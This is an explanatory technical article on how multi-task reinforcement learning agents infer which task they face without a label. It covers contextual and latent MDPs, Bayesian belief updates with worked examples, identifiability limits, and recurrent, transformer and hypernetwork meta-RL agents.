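# How Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Agents Work Out Which Task They Face Without Being Told

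## One policy, many tasks and no label

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. Each action changes the agent's surroundings and produces a numerical score, and over many attempts the agent comes to favour actions that lead to higher scores. Many of the best-known agents each learned a single problem, such as one board game or video game. Multi-task reinforcement learning trains one agent on many problems. Usually the agent gets a task label, an extra input that identifies the current problem, such as an index or an instruction like "open the drawer".

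Some agents get no label and have to work out the task from what they observe, much as a driver learns how a hired car handles from the first few corners and the first press of the brake. Whether an agent that can do this with familiar tasks can also cope with an unfamiliar one is a separate, harder question.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step the agent is in a state *s*, which for a robot arm might be the angles and speeds of its joints plus the position of a cup. It picks an action *a*, such as a torque on each joint. The transition rule, P(s′ | s, a), also called the dynamics of the task, gives the probability of each possible next state s′. The reward rule, R(s, a), gives the numerical reward the agent receives. "Markov" means that the probability of what comes next depends only on the current state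 and action, not on how the agent got to *s*.

A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and training changes the network's weights to raise the expected return. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, which is one run from a starting state to the goal or a time limit. Most formulations discount later rewards, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return.

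In a single MDP, the agent needs no memory, because some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal. This no longer holds when the agent could be in any of several MDPs and can't observe which one.

### A family of tasks with something hidden

*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) gave such families their usual name. A contextual MDP is a set of MDPs that share their states and actions, together with a variable, the context, that specifies one of them. In the paper's example, a website serves a visitor whose age, location and device affect how they respond to each page. These stay the same throughout the visit, and the site cannot observe them, but it can observe the visitor's clicks. Hallak and colleagues also point out that an agent that must identify the context afresh in every episode loses some reward each time, compared with an agent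 that knows it, so the total shortfall grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, include the context in the state. The full state is a pair (s, c), where *c* cannot change within an episode, and the designer decides whether the agent observes *c*. If the agent does not, it faces a partially observable MDP, in which the hidden part of the state is the identity of the task. The same visible state may then call for different actions in different tasks, and the agent can use only what happened earlier to tell the tasks apart. The best policy for a hidden task therefore depends in general on the history, or on an adequate summary of it, as Beck, Vuorio and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

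*Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) gave an earlier, narrower definition, which covers families of tasks where only the dynamics vary. For example, an agent swings bats of different weights and lengths, but its goal is always to swing the bat, so the reward rule stays the same. A few hidden numbers fully specify the dynamics of each task. They are drawn when the task starts and stay constant until the next one begins. The agent knows when it has picked up a new bat, but not which bat it is. Later papers use the term more loosely, so a "hidden-parameter MDP" may not be about dynamics alone. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), for instance, lets the hidden parameter affect rewards and drift during an episode.

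### Where the evidence comes from

An agent without a label can recognise its task from a single observation, from the transitions it experiences, or from the rewards it receives.

A static cue is a feature of a single observation that reveals the task. Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) tried to limit such cues in *Meta-World*, a benchmark of 50 simulated skills for one robot arm. The arm's observation is a list of 39 numbers, mostly the positions and orientations of the gripper and nearby objects. If the door always stood in one spot and the drawer in another, a network could memorise that anything in the first spot is a door, and so identify the task without remembering past steps or touching anything. Yu and colleagues therefore vary the positions within every skill, so much that closing a drawer and pushing a block can look nearly the same.

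Suppose two bats produce identical observations but one is heavier. The agent cannot tell them apart while it stands still, but once it swings, the same torque from the same state speeds up the heavier bat less. The evidence is the whole transition, meaning the state, action and next state together. The agent has to remember it because a later snapshot of a moving bat does not show what torque set it moving.

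Beck and colleagues illustrate the role of rewards with a toy problem in which the agent starts at the centre of a circle and the goal is hidden somewhere on the rim. Moving left has the same effect wherever the goal is, so the agent can't learn where to go from transitions alone. It can learn this only from whether it receives a reward. Beck and colleagues therefore include the previous reward in what the agent observes.

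An agent infers its task from dynamics, in the strict sense, only when its evidence comes from transitions. With a static cue, it classifies a single input. In the example of the goal on the circle, the tasks differ in what they reward but share the same physics. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019) make nearly the same distinctions in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, where they write down the agent's belief, meaning the probability of each task given the history so far. This belief depends on how common each task is, the initial state, the transitions and the rewards.

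An agent that copes with varied dynamics without a label has not necessarily inferred anything from a sequence of transitions. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) describes a grid world where a hidden wind pushes the agent towards one wall after each move. An agent crossing the open floor drifts downwind, so after a while its position alone is evidence about the wind, which a network with no memory can use. Along the downwind wall, the agent's transitions give no evidence about the wind because it cannot drift any further.

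In some families of tasks, the environment holds no clue to which task the agent faces. *DISC* (2026), a paper on robots that learn from human demonstrations instead of by reinforcement, describes a real-world test with three objects and three containers, which makes nine tasks. A red apple could go into any of the three containers, and it behaves the same way whichever one the person has in mind, so only the instruction identifies the task. Without the instruction or a reward to learn from, even the best possible policy could only guess.

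### Multi-task learning and meta-reinforcement learning

Yu and colleagues define two standard problems. In multi-task reinforcement learning, the policy is π(a | s, z), where *z* encodes the identity of the task, and the score is the average return over the training tasks, with no separate test set. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. The policy does not receive *z*, and the score comes from tasks absent from training. In the hardest version of Meta-World, the agent trains on 45 of the skills and must then learn new ones with little practice. Beck and colleagues regard the multi-task problem as broadly easier, since an agent that knows its task need not explore to identify it.

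A multi-task agent without a task label has to identify its task, as a meta-reinforcement learning agent does, but it meets only tasks it has practised, so identification can amount to picking one from a known list. A high score in this setting is good evidence that the agent acts well on the tasks in that list, but it doesn't show what the agent would do with a task outside it.

Two early papers posed this in-between problem explicitly. In *Deep Decentralized Multi-task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Omidshafiei, Pazis and colleagues (2017) studied teams of agents that each see only part of the scene. One of their motivating examples is a group of underwater vehicles that must repair deep-sea equipment in varying currents. They argued that the identity of a task is often unobservable in practice. Their teams saw a task's index during learning but not during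 execution, so each agent had to infer the task implicitly from its own noisy observations. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained a single agent on 57 Atari games without giving its policy the index, and the agent exceeded median human performance. They wrote that it would have to infer its task "purely from the stream of raw observations and/or early rewards". The observations probably help a lot in Atari, because the games look so different from one another.

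Both papers used labels during training. Hessel and colleagues used the index to estimate how much return to expect in each game, and withheld it only from the policy. Humplik and colleagues trained part of their agent to predict task descriptions that the designer already had, then dropped the descriptions at test time. "Unlabelled" therefore tends to describe what the finished policy receives, even though its training may have used a good deal of label information.

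### Why designers withhold the label

The simplest reason an agent might not get a task label is that there may be nobody to supply it. A simulator can provide the exact friction of its floor, but a robot on a real floor isn't given that number, so a policy that relied on it in simulation would lack an input it needs. Kirk and colleagues make this point about transfer from simulation to reality in general, noting that the designer can often provide the context during training but not afterwards.

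A second reason is that the most common label, a one-hot vector, does not extend to new tasks. The vector has one position for each training task, with a one in the current task's position and zeros elsewhere. A vector built for 50 training tasks has no position for a fifty-first. Adding a position does not help, because the network has never learned what a one there means. Beck and colleagues note that an agent that infers a richer description of the task from data may still succeed on a new task where an agent that depends on the label would fail.

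This argument applies more to task indices than to labels in general, because a sentence can describe a task that no one has listed. In *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2025) supply a language instruction with each of 200 control tasks and report rapid adaptation to unseen ones. But an instruction such as "lift the box" still leaves out the box's weight. Knowing the context also doesn't always help. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites findings that direct access to the context sometimes brings no benefit, and treats the best way to feed it to an agent as an open question.

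### New tasks, near and far

Suppose an agent has trained on boxes of every weight from 1 to 5 kilograms, except for a few that the designer set aside. If 3.3 kilograms is one of those, success with a 3.3-kilogram box is interpolation, because the weight is new but inside the training range. An 8-kilogram box is outside the range and requires extrapolation. Kirk and colleagues add a case for when two things vary, which they call combinatorial interpolation. For example, an agent might have lifted boxes of every weight on a smooth floor, but only the lightest box on rougher floors. A 3-kilogram box on a slightly rough floor then combines a weight and a roughness that the agent has seen separately but never together.

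Many papers use the term "out-of-distribution tasks" instead. *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) defines these as tasks with zero probability in training and positive probability at test. A task can meet this definition and still lie inside the training range. If the agent trained on boxes of exactly 1, 2, 4 and 5 kilograms, a 3-kilogram box is out-of-distribution because it had zero probability in training. A claim of out-of-distribution success can therefore refer to the 3-kilogram box or the 8-kilogram box, and it is a much stronger claim for the 8-kilogram box, which lies outside the range.

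Some sets of tasks do not vary along a continuous range. Yu and colleagues chose their 50 skills so that continuous parameters could not describe the differences between them, such as the difference between reaching for a puck and opening a window. The same difficulty arises in Procgen, a suite of video games whose levels a program generates from random seeds. The standard protocol trains on 200 levels and tests on the full distribution, but the seeds have no meaningful order, so no one can tell from them how similar a new level is to the training levels.

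Tests also differ in how much practice they allow. In zero-shot testing the agent meets the new task with no further weight updates, while in few-shot testing it first gets a small amount of practice. Kirk and colleagues stress that in zero-shot testing an agent with memory may still change its behaviour as evidence comes in, provided it does so within the single episode that counts. Beck and colleagues define the number of shots as the number of free episodes before scoring begins, so an agent that plays two such episodes and carries its memory into a third is a few-shot learner even if its weights don't change. Free episodes make a considerable difference to an agent that must discover a hidden friction coefficient, because they let it slide and fall on purpose to find out how slippery the floor is, when those experiments would otherwise count against its score.

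## What transitions can and cannot reveal about a task

An agent that slides and falls on purpose collects evidence about the floor, and probability theory determines how strong that evidence is. The calculation is simplest when the agent knows the dynamics of every possible task but not which one it is in. Real agents know far less, but this ideal case shows the best any agent could do with the same evidence.

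### Updating a belief

Suppose there are M possible tasks, and write b(m) for the probability the agent gives to task m. At the start, b(m) is the share of episodes in which task m comes up. Each time the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and arrives in s′, it multiplies b(m) by the probability of that outcome under task m. It then divides all M results by their sum, so that they add up to one again:

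b′(m) = b(m) Pₘ(s′ | s, a) / Σₖ b(k) Pₖ(s′ | s, a)

This formula applies Bayes' rule one step at a time. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) also includes the probability of the observed reward under task m, so that rewards count as evidence too. The agent's own choice of action drops out of the formula because the agent chose without knowing the task. A task whose probability starts at zero stays at zero, so the agent can never recognise a true task that was missing from its list.

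Suppose an agent on a slippery floor faces one of two equally common tasks. Each step makes it slip with probability 0.1 in task A and 0.4 in task B. If the agent slips on its first step, multiplying each task's prior probability by its probability of a slip gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for A and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for B. Dividing by the sum of the two products raises the belief in B from 0.5 to 0.8. If the agent had not slipped, the products would have been 0.45 for A and 0.30 for B, and the belief in B would have fallen to 0.4.

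Longer histories are easier to follow using odds. Each slip multiplies the odds of B against A by 4, and each safe step multiplies them by two thirds. If the odds start even, two slips and two safe steps, in any order, raise them to 64/9, or about 7 to 1 for B.

We can estimate how long identification usually takes by adding up the evidence from each step as natural logarithms, measured in nats. A slip adds ln 4 = 1.386 nats in favour of B, and a safe step takes away 0.405. If B is the true task, the average gain per step is 0.4 × 1.386 − 0.6 × 0.405 = 0.311 nats towards B. If A is true, it is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 1.386 = 0.226 nats towards A. Odds of 99 to 1 correspond to 4.6 nats, so the agent needs about 15 steps to become that sure of B and about 20 to become that sure of A. Task A takes longer because the main sign of it is the absence of slips, and each safe step is only weak evidence.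 Four slips in a row are enough to reach those odds for B, while A needs at least twelve safe steps.

These numbers depend heavily on how different the tasks are. If B's slip rate were 0.12 instead of 0.4, the agent would need about 2,200 steps to reach the same odds when B is true. But confusing two such similar floors would probably reduce its reward only slightly.

### Acting on the state and the belief together

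An agent's belief about which task it faces does not by itself determine what it should do. An agent that is 80 per cent sure of task B could act as if B were certain, choose actions that work reasonably well for both tasks, or take a few steps to find out more.

Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, trace the solution to work by Bellman and Kalaba in 1959. The idea is to treat the pair (s, b), the visible state together with the belief, as a single larger state, which they call a hyperstate. The usual modern version, which builds on earlier work by Martin, is the Bayes-adaptive MDP of Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*. The probability of the next visible state is the average of the tasks' predictions, weighted by the belief, and once that state is known the new belief follows from the update rule. The next pair therefore depends only on the current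 pair and the action. That makes the whole thing an ordinary MDP, and the standard equation for the best achievable return applies. When all tasks share one reward rule, it reads:

V(s, b) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) V(s′, b′) ]

The sum runs over possible next states s′, P(s′ | s, b, a) is the weighted average prediction, and b′ is the belief after seeing s′.

A policy that solves this equation is optimal because the belief preserves everything in the history that bears on the task, so the agent loses nothing by forgetting the rest, and because the equation values each outcome at the updated belief b′. The value of an action that produces information therefore includes exactly the future reward that the information makes possible, and the agent needs no separate bonus for curiosity. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) points out that such a policy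 looks adaptive to someone who sees only the states, but is a fixed mapping from hyperstates to actions.

"Optimal" here means best on average over the tasks the agent thought possible, when it isn't told which one it faces. An agent that knew the task would generally earn more reward. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing car on an unfamiliar track. The Bayes-optimal driver brakes a few times early to learn how slippery the surface is, which makes the first lap slower than that of a driver who already knew.

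### When the evidence is somewhere else

In the slippery-floor example above, every step was informative. Now suppose only some squares are icy, and the agent never slips on the dry squares in either task. A step on a dry square has the same outcome in A and B, so the update multiplies both probabilities by the same number. The belief stays at 0.5 however long the agent walks there.

Whether the agent should visit the ice depends on how much it could gain. Suppose it has 100 deliveries to make. The dry route earns 8 points per trip. A shortcut crosses one icy square and earns 10 points, or nothing if the agent slips. The shortcut is worth 9 points on average in task A and 6 in task B. If the two tasks are equally likely, it averages 7.5 points, less than the dry route's 8.

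An agent that picks the best route for its current estimate takes the dry one. It sees no slips or safe steps on ice, so its belief doesn't change and it takes the dry route on all 100 trips, even in task A, where it gives up a point every time. Duff and Barto describe this failure in a method from 1965, which plans as if the average estimate were the truth, acts, updates and repeats. Control theorists call this a problem of identifiability. The agent can't detect its mistake because its behaviour produces the same observations whether its estimate is right or wrong.

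Suppose instead that the agent takes the shortcut for the first 20 trips and keeps using it only if it has slipped four times or fewer. The trial earns 10 points less on average than the dry route. The agent then keeps the shortcut with probability 0.96 in task A and wrongly keeps it with probability 0.05 in task B. Its expected total is about 824 points, compared with 800 for an agent that never tries the shortcut and 850 for one told the task. The Bayes-optimal policy must do at least as well as the fixed trial, since it can give up sooner after a run of early slips. With only three deliveries left, the agent would take the dry route under the same equation, because it would have no time to benefit from what it learned.

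### Why the ideal solution is out of reach

The slip example is easy to solve because the agent only has to count slips and safe steps. Most problems have far more hyperstates. If an agent has no short list of possible tasks and starts with every transition probability unknown, it must count how often each action in each state led to each next state. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the number of reachable hyperstates then grows like |S|ᵗ, where |S| is the number of visible states and t is the number of steps. With ten states, looking ten steps ahead means about ten billion hyperstates. Bellman called this growth the "problem of the expanding grid".

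Planning for a hidden task is easier when the task comes from a short list of known tasks, but it is still hard. Kwon and colleagues cite a proof that exact planning for a hidden task is PSPACE-hard, which means computer scientists believe no fast algorithm can solve it in general. One standard approximation divides the space of beliefs into a grid, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of tasks.

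Practical methods are approximate. A simple one draws a single task at random according to the belief, acts for a while as if it were the true one, then updates the belief and draws again. This works on the icy shortcut, since at even odds the agent draws task A half the time and tries the ice. But it can miss an action whose only benefit is information. A driver who knew the track would never brake just to test it, so a driver who always acts as if the track were known would never make the test. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* also describes methods that search forward through simulated futures, which handle such cases better but had been shown to work mostly on small problems. Neural networks that approximate the belief, discussed further below, avoid calculating it explicitly.

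### Tasks that share their dynamics

An agent cannot tell tasks apart if its evidence doesn't differ between them, however much computing power it has. When tasks differ only in their rewards, as with the goal hidden on the rim of a circle, transitions alone never change the agent's belief about which task it faces.

Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Task aware dreamer for task generalization in reinforcement learning* that when tasks share their dynamics, an agent that remembers all its past states and actions but none of its rewards can do no better than an agent with no memory. Its history looks the same in every task, so its average return equals what it would earn in a single task whose rewards are the average over all of them. That single task is an ordinary MDP, so some memoryless policy is optimal for it.

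An agent that remembers past rewards can do far better than one that ignores them. In one construction there are n tasks and n actions, and task i rewards only action i. The rewards are tiny for the first n steps and large afterwards. An agent that ignores past rewards gets 1/n of the optimal return on average. An agent that remembers them can try each action once while the rewards are tiny, then repeat the one that was rewarded, which brings its return arbitrarily close to the optimum.

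Their appendix also describes a case in which the agent cannot identify the task in time. All n tasks share a corridor of T states, and every action moves the agent one state forward. Every reward is zero except in the second-to-last state, where task i gives a reward of 1 for action i. Until the agent acts in that state, it has seen the same states and the same zero rewards in every task, and afterward it has no decisions left that affect its reward. Whatever it remembers, it can therefore succeed in only one of the n tasks, and if it chooses at random, it succeeds one time in n on average.

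The result depends on the agent having only one episode. If it could play the corridor repeatedly and keep its memory between episodes, each failure would rule out one task, and it would know which task it faced after at most n − 1 failures. A few-shot agent with enough unscored episodes can therefore easily solve a family of tasks that is hopeless for a zero-shot agent.

Failing to identify the task matters only if the tasks call for different behaviour. Ying and colleagues measure how much it matters in a given state with what they call task distribution relevance. This is the value of the best action in each task, averaged over tasks, minus the highest average value that any single action achieves. If going left is worth 1 and going right 0 in one task, and the reverse holds in the other, the best action is worth 1 in each task but either action averages 0.5, so the relevance is 1 − 0.5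 = 0.5. If the same action is best in both tasks, the relevance is zero, and knowing the task would not change what the agent does in that state.

Their experiments partly support this. They compared their agent, which remembers rewards, with Dreamer, which learns a model of its world and remembers only observations and actions. On two pole-balancing tasks that call for the same behaviour, both agents scored above 970. On four tasks in which a two-legged simulated robot had to run or flip, forwards or backwards, versions of their agent averaged 550 to 589, while Dreamer averaged 241. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of remembering rewards, because their agent also learned to predict task labels during training. In addition, TD-MPC, another agent without reward memory, scored 467 on the robot tasks, higher than MAMBA, which remembers rewards and scored 376.

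### Opposite actions in the same state

A more basic problem is that a memoryless policy cannot distinguish tasks that look the same, even when they require different actions. Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues illustrate this in *Same State, Different Task* with a grid divided into four rooms. The agent starts in the same place in two tasks, but the goal is in the room below in one and in the room to the left in the other. The start looks identical in both tasks, but the best first move differs. A memoryless policy that goes down with probability p goes the right way with probability p in one task and at most 1 − p in the other, so its chance of a correct first move, averaged over the two tasks, is at most one half.

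Kessler and colleagues distinguish this problem, which they call interference, from forgetting. A network forgets when training on a new task overwrites what it learned on an old one, and replaying stored experience from the old task during training often prevents this. Replay doesn't prevent interference, because the stored data contain the same state and action with different rewards, and a network fitted to both tends towards an average that may be right for neither task.

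Kessler and colleagues' remedy, OWL, is a network with shared early layers and a separate output layer, or head, for each task. OWL receives the task's identity during training but not at test time, when it chooses the head whose predictions best fit the observed rewards. It therefore infers its task from rewards rather than dynamics. On tasks it had never seen, OWL succeeded up to six times as often as an agent trained with replay. Part of this success may come from combining familiar behaviours, since OWL can switch heads in the middle of an episode.

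Kwon and colleagues note that if M tasks are equally common and rewards are never negative, the best memoryless policy earns at least 1/M of what the best policy with memory earns. This is because the agent can always pick the task with the highest possible return and follow that task's optimal policy in every task. In the example with n rewarded actions, an agent that ignores past rewards earns almost exactly this fraction, so the 1/M guarantee cannot be improved in general.

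In the four rooms, memory cannot help at the first step because there is no history yet, so an agent that sees only its position must guess the task. It can correct the guess later only if a reward or an unexpected transition along the way differs between the tasks.

### Learning the tasks without labels

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the dynamics of every task on its list. In practice it has to learn them, and without labels it doesn't know which of its past episodes came from the same task. Theorists study this problem as learning in a latent MDP, which is a contextual MDP with M possible tasks and a context that the agent never observes.

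Kwon and colleagues proved that some latent MDPs with M tasks, S states and A actions require on the order of (SA/M)ᴹ/ε² episodes to learn a policy whose return is within ε of the best. With 100 states and 10 actions, ignoring the ε² and a constant factor, that is 250,000 episodes for two tasks and about 320 billion for five.

The hard case works like a combination lock. The agent gets a reward only in task 1, and only if it performs the right M actions in order. A wrong action in task 1 leads to a dead end. Each of the other tasks reverses this rule at one step, where the right action leads to the dead end and the wrong ones lead onward. The reversals balance out, so at any given step every action has the same chance of leading to the dead end. The agent therefore learns from a wrong sequence only that this sequence is wrong. With ten actions and five tasks, there are 100,000 sequences to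 try.

The transitions in the lock do differ between tasks. If someone told the agent after each episode which task it had been in, it could quickly learn from the task 1 episodes alone which first action avoids the dead end. Kwon and colleagues proved that such labels, even if given only after the episode, remove the need for exponentially many episodes in every latent MDP, however similar its tasks are, provided the agent has a good enough planner. This strongly supports the common practice of training with labels and withholding them only from the finished policy.

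Without labels, most known methods for learning quickly require the tasks to be clearly different. The strictest condition, called δ-separation, is that any two tasks differ by at least δ in their outcome probabilities for every state and action. Any behaviour then produces evidence about the task, so the agent can sort its episodes by task after fairly few steps. Kwon and colleagues' algorithm also needs a roughly correct model of each task to start from. In their simulations with seven tasks and 15 states, an agent that started from a good model did as well as one that received labels after each episode, while an agent that started from a poor model settled on a worse policy. Their method for finding a starting model from unlabelled data used a million short episodes on smaller problems with three tasks, and it still failed when δ was below 0.2.

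In *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) proved that episodes of about log(M/ε)/δ² steps are close to both necessary and sufficient for learning from a reasonable number of episodes. Here M is the number of tasks, ε is the target error, and δ measures how much the tasks differ. An agent needs roughly this many steps to identify its task from its transitions. Halving the difference between tasks makes the required episode four times as long.

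For the slippery floor, where the two slip rates differ by δ = 0.3, their bound guarantees that the chance of misidentifying the task is below 1 per cent after 118 steps. The odds typically reach 99 to 1 after only 15 or 20. The bound requires more steps partly because it applies to a number of steps fixed in advance, and partly because it must hold for every family of tasks with the same δ.

The floor with only a few icy squares fails the condition because the tasks are identical on dry ground. It also fails a milder condition that Chen and colleagues consider, that the tasks be distinguishable under every policy, because an agent can stay off the ice. They can relax the requirement further and require only that the tasks be distinguishable under an optimal policy, but then their algorithm must be given a policy known to expose the differences. For the icy floor, someone would have to tell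 the agent in advance to walk on the ice.

*RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) removed the separation requirement. For any fixed number of tasks, its algorithm learns a near-optimal policy from a number of episodes that is polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the episode length, which matches the 2021 lower bound up to polynomial factors. This shows that learning with polynomially many episodes is possible in principle, but the bound is far too large to guide the training of a real agent. Even with two tasks, it grows with at least the 18th power of the number of states and the 23rd power of the episode length.

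## Memory that infers the task implicitly

In practice, many agents use a policy with memory instead of calculating a belief. Their designers train the policy on many tasks to maximize reward, and this training determines what the memory keeps.

### A learning algorithm inside the network

Two papers from November 2016 set out the basic method: *RL²*, by Duan, Schulman and colleagues, and *Learning to reinforcement learn*, by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues. Both train a recurrent neural network, which carries a list of numbers called the hidden state from each step to the next.

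RL² trains a network in trials, each consisting of a fixed number of episodes on one randomly drawn task. The network's hidden state resets at the start of each trial. At each step, the network receives the current state, its previous action, the reward that followed, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. It combines these with the old hidden state to compute a new one, which determines the probability of each action. When an episode ends within a trial, the agent returns to a starting state but keeps its hidden state, so what happened in the first episode can affect its behaviour in the second. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over whole trials.

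The network receives no instruction to identify its task during this procedure. Over many trials, its weights slowly come to reflect what the tasks have in common, while its hidden state changes at every step and can hold information about the current task. Wang and colleagues froze the weights before testing, so any adaptation to a new task had to happen in the hidden state.

The network can only use evidence it receives. Wang and colleagues trained a small network on pairs of slot machines with unknown payout rates, and it lost less reward than two standard hand-designed algorithms. When they removed the reward from its inputs, it did no better than chance. A slot machine has no changing state to observe, so the rewards were the only evidence of the payout rates.

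### Why reward alone can produce something like a belief

In the icy shortcut example, each delivery is one episode and a trial has 100 deliveries. Slips are more common in task B, where the shortcut earns less than the dry route. Over many training trials, the shortcut therefore tends to earn low reward after several slips and high reward after several safe crossings. If the hidden state is the same in both cases, the network has to act the same way in both and loses reward. A change in the weights that leaves some trace of the slips in the hidden state lets the network act differently, so training favours that change.

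For this problem, the best policy needs to remember only the log odds of B against A and how many deliveries remain. The log odds rise after each slip and fall after each safe crossing.

However, training for reward encourages an agent to keep track of only the distinctions that affect its actions. An agent that tries the shortcut 20 times and then commits to a route has to count its slips during those tries, but afterwards it only has to remember which route it chose. If two tasks call for the same behaviour, the agent has no incentive to tell them apart. Its hidden state may therefore contain much less than the full belief, even if it earns the highest possible return.

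The objective also encourages exploration. A network trained to maximise the reward from each delivery separately would never try the ice. RL² maximises the total reward over the trial, so later gains can make up for any reward lost on an early crossing.

Duan and colleagues tested RL² on small random problems with ten states and five actions, where the transition probabilities and rewards differed from task to task. With 10 episodes per task, RL² earned 156 points, and the best of several hand-designed algorithms earned 150. With 100 episodes, RL² fell slightly behind, with 1,914 points against 1,974. In simulated mazes that the agent had not seen before, its successful routes averaged 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second, although it sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again.

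Another experiment by Duan and colleagues suggests that RL²'s network had enough memory to perform better, but learning from reward had not found the right weights. On a problem with 50 slot machines and 500 pulls, RL² earned 439 points, compared with 464 for the Gittins index, a near-optimal method for such problems. When they trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins index's choices, it matched that method's performance.

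### Recurrent agents against specialised methods

For several years, researchers mostly used recurrent agents as a weak baseline for more elaborate methods, such as those that train a separate network to estimate the task. In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) argued that recurrent agents had performed poorly largely because they were poorly implemented. Their tuned recurrent agents matched or beat six specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments.

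The important changes were practical. Agents of this kind usually have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future return. Giving each its own recurrent network made training more stable. Using an off-policy algorithm, which reuses stored experience from earlier versions of the policy, also helped. The best length of history varied between problems. In one test where a one-legged robot's physical properties varied, training on sequences of 5 steps instead of 64 raised the success rate outside the training range from 29 to 42 per cent, so the agent probably didn't need a long history there.

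In *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL*, Beck, Xiong and colleagues (2023) pointed out weaknesses in the comparison. For meta-reinforcement learning, Ni and colleagues compared their agent with only one specialised method and tuned their own agent more. On the four harder meta-reinforcement learning problems, their agent won on one, roughly tied on one and lost on two.

Beck and colleagues gave every method the same tuning budget and found that a plain recurrent network was indeed weak. The strongest method overall combined a recurrent network with a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network. In this agent, the history determines the weights of a small policy, which takes the current state as input. The agent learned only from reward, but it did better overall than methods trained explicitly to infer the task. Part of the gain came from giving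 the policy the current state directly, so it did not have to recover the state from memory.

The closest result to an exception came from a simulated walking robot with 65 physical parameters that varied from task to task, where a method with explicit inference finished slightly ahead. These tasks differed only in dynamics, while those in the other robot problems differed in the direction or speed that earned reward. The gap was small and the results came from three training runs per method, so this is only weak evidence that varied dynamics favour explicit inference.

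### Attention over a long history

A recurrent network has to discard some information before it is clear what will be useful later. A transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, can instead keep a record of each recent step. Each record has a key, used to find it, and a value, which holds its content. At the current step, the network computes a query, compares it with every key, and averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query more closely. A record from 1,000 steps ago can then directly affect the next action if it is still within the context, the stretch of history that the network can read.

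In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) measured this advantage with a T-shaped maze. The agent sees at the start which branch holds the goal, then walks down a long corridor before turning. Agents with transformers still turned correctly when the corridor took 1,500 steps, while agents with LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, began to fail at about 250.

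They then moved the clue one step behind the starting point, so the agent had to step away from the goal to see it, and that step was rewarded only at the end of the corridor. Both kinds of agent failed when the reward came 250 steps later. The transformer could have remembered the clue, but it had not learned that fetching it was worthwhile. Credit assignment means working out which earlier action led to a later reward. An agent that must test its surroundings to identify its task faces the same problem, since the test sets the agent back at first and helps only later. An agent that receives the evidence without any special effort may need only a long memory.

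In *AMAGO*, Grigsby, Fan and Zhu (2023) tried to extend both memory and planning. They trained one transformer, shared by the actor and the critic, on histories that can cover a whole trial. To extend planning, they also raised the discount factor. Most earlier methods had used 0.99 or less for stability, but at 0.99 a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1 per cent of its value, compared with about 61 per cent at 0.999. AMAGO learns with several discount factors at once, so some still provide a useful signal when the highest doesn't. With settings tuned on only one problem from POPGym, a collection of memory problems, it achieved record results across the collection. A higher discount factor lets a late reward raise the estimated value of an early action that tests which task the agent faces, but the agent still has to try that action by chance during training.

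Longer histories also take more computation. When a model compares every step with every other, doubling the context length roughly quadruples the work. Recurrent networks avoid this quadratic growth, but they have to process a history one step at a time during training. The tuned recurrent agent of 2021 took 17.5 times as long to train as one memoryless method, even though it needed less experience.

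### Tasks with very different returns

When one policy learns many quite different tasks, the tasks with larger returns can dominate training, a problem that has little to do with inferring the task. Suppose the typical return is 10 in one task and 1,000 in another, and the critic overestimates both by 10 per cent. With the usual squared error, the first mistake adds 1² = 1 to the loss and the second adds 100² = 10,000. Training then concentrates on the second task and may barely improve the first.

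Hessel and colleagues solved the problem of differing return scales in Atari by rescaling each game's returns separately, which required the game's index during training. In *AMAGO-2*, Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues (2024) allowed no task labels during training or at test time, and their agent is not told which task is active or how many tasks there are.

The method trains the critic to classify returns instead of predicting them directly. It first compresses each return *x* to sign(x) ln(1 + |x|), which turns 10 into 2.40 and 1,000 into 6.91. It then splits the result between the two nearest markers on a fixed scale. If the markers were whole numbers, 2.40 would become a target of 60 per cent on marker 2 and 40 per cent on marker 3. The critic learns to predict these percentages. A 10 per cent overestimate now moves the compressed value by 0.09 in a task with a return of 10 and by 0.10 in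 a task with a return of 1,000, so the two errors count about equally.

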